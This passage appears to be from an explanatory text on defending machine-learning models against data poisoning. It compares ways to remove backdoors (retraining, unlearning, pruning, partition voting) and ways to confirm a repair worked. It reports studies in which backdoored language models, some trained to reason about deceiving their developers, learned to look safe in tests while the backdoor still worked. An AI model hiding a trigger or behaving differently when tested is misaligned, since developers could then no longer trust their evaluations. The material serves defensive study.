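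The backdoors survived, especially in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers. Adversarial training also taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests without the trigger even though the backdoor still worked. But the researchers deliberately built persistent backdoors, so their results do not show how often a small amount of poison would survive the same training.

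Later results vary on whether further training removes a backdoor. Clean fine-tuning almost eliminated the one in Souly and colleagues' Llama model, but the one in Hu and colleagues' largest agents survived all their post-training. A developer therefore has to measure the effect of retraining each time.

A developer who knows the trigger can train on examples that contain it and have the correct answer. This may take more examples than the attack did. In the toy spam filter, reversing the effect of the 40 poisoned messages with correctly labelled spam takes about

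10 × (3 + e³ − 1) ≈ 221 messages

Each correction has less effect than the one before, because the filter's prediction gets closer to the right answer.

### Unlearning and pruning

Unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular examples from a finished model. Gradient ascent, a common method, runs training in reverse and raises the loss on the poisoned examples:

θ_new = θ + α × ∇L(poisoned examples)

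The step size α has to be small because the formula puts no limit on the loss, which can keep rising until the model breaks. Thota and Nilizadeh used a tenth of the fine-tuning learning rate. They checked the model's summaries every ten steps and stopped if their quality fell below 95% of its starting level.

The table compares this method with several others on data with 10% poison. It shows the share of poisoned behaviour each removed and the change in ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with reference summaries on a scale from 0 to 1.

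| Method | Poisoned behaviour removed | Change in ROUGE-1 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the detected poison | 100% | 0 | 18 |
| Gradient ascent | 85.3% | −0.004 | 14 |
| Training ten models on separate shards and retraining the affected ones | 76.1% | −0.010 | 22 |
| Pruning the 5% of neurons most active on the poison | 70.0% | −0.017 | 8 |
| Adversarial training | 59.0% | −0.013 | 25 |

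Unlearning took 14 minutes, only four fewer than retraining, and left about 15% of the poisoned behaviour. Finding the poison took another 14 minutes, so detection and unlearning together took 28. Thota and Nilizadeh claim elsewhere in the paper that their method is four to six times more efficient than retraining, but these times do not support that. The saving could be real for the larger models, where unlearning took about 8 minutes and retraining took several hours, although computing influence beforehand took three hours. They did not test backdoors.

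Pruning removes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor depends on only a few of them. Hughes and colleagues tried five kinds of pruning on their backdoored models. Removing half of the attention heads cut the average success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals from about 21% to 10%. Removing half of the MLP layers, which process each token separately, cut it to 7%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to between 0.43 and 0.45, about three-quarters of the original. Random guessing would score about 0.25, so the models lost around 40% of their advantage over chance.

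Backdoors that made a model's tone negative were harder to remove. Pruning half of the same components lowered their success rate from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of general knowledge. When Hughes and colleagues pruned 90%, the success rate rose to 61–81%, although the models scored at chance on MMLU. They conclude that these backdoors are spread more widely through the network than those that suppress refusals. The rise is hard to interpret because another language model rated the tone and may have mislabeled the broken text. In either case, pruning damaged the models too much to be a good repair on its own.

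### Limiting each example to one vote

A developer can also limit the damage before any check fails. In deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi proposed, the developer divides the training data into groups, trains a separate model on each, and takes the models' most common answer. The developer assigns each example to a group based only on its content, for instance by hashing it, so an attacker's example can affect only one model.

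Suppose 101 spam filters vote on a message, and 80 classify it as spam while 21 classify it as legitimate. Each poisoned example can change at most one vote, so even after 29 changes, spam would still win by 51 to 50. If the attacker planted no more than 29 examples, the result is therefore the same as it would have been without them. This guarantee holds for any kind of poison, including a backdoor, and for inputs that contain the trigger. It does not guarantee that the original answer was correct.

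This becomes expensive for large models. Withstanding 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of more than 500 votes, so the developer needs at least 501 models, even if they all agree. Training them all can cost no more than training one model of the same size on all the data, but each would learn from only 0.2% of the data and be much weaker. Every answer would also require running all 501. Votes are also hard to count with language models, because they can phrase the same answer in many ways.

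Starting all the models from one pretrained model would make them stronger, but the guarantee would then cover only the fine-tuning data. Voting is most practical for small classifiers or for fine-tuning on data from many suppliers. If all of a supplier's data goes into one group, a dishonest supplier can change only one vote, no matter how many examples they contribute.

### Confirming that the repair worked

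After repairing untargeted degradation, the developer uses the same paired test that detected the fall to check that accuracy has returned to its normal range, both overall and on each important subject. The final check should use fresh sentinel inputs, because a developer who tries several repairs and keeps the one with the best score may have picked one that scored well by chance.

A developer who checks only ROUGE, the usual quality score, can also miss part of the damage and the recovery after unlearning. In Thota and Nilizadeh's experiments, poisoned models copied more from the source text instead of rephrasing it. On a scale where higher scores mean more copying, clean models scored 0.59–0.71, poisoned models scored 0.77–0.90, and poisoned models after unlearning scored 0.62–0.74.

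Li and colleagues use a control to help show whether removing the suspected examples caused the model to recover. They retrain the model without those examples, retrain it separately without the same number of randomly chosen ones, and repeat both with three random starting points. If the model recovers equally well after random removal, the suspected examples probably did not cause the failure.

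For a backdoor, the developer tests whether the known trigger still produces the payload, using enough different prompts and repeated samples to detect a payload that appears only rarely. The test should include similar strings and, for a topic trigger, related names. The developer should run it after all post-training, because Hu and colleagues' backdoor became much easier to detect at that stage.

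A model may still have a second backdoor after the first trigger stops working. If the spammer planted both "tamarind" and "quince", a developer who unlearns only the messages containing "tamarind" may leave the other backdoor intact, even though the model passes every test of the known trigger. Shan and colleagues' method traces only the attack that someone has observed, although it did find the poison for two triggers when both led to the same wrong label and appeared in the same input. Retraining without anything the spammer contributed would remove both backdoors, provided he used no other source.

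The developer can test whether a repair short of full retraining also removes backdoors it doesn't target. To do this, the developer plants two harmless backdoors in a separate copy of the model and targets only one. If the other still works, the same repair could leave an unknown backdoor in the real model.
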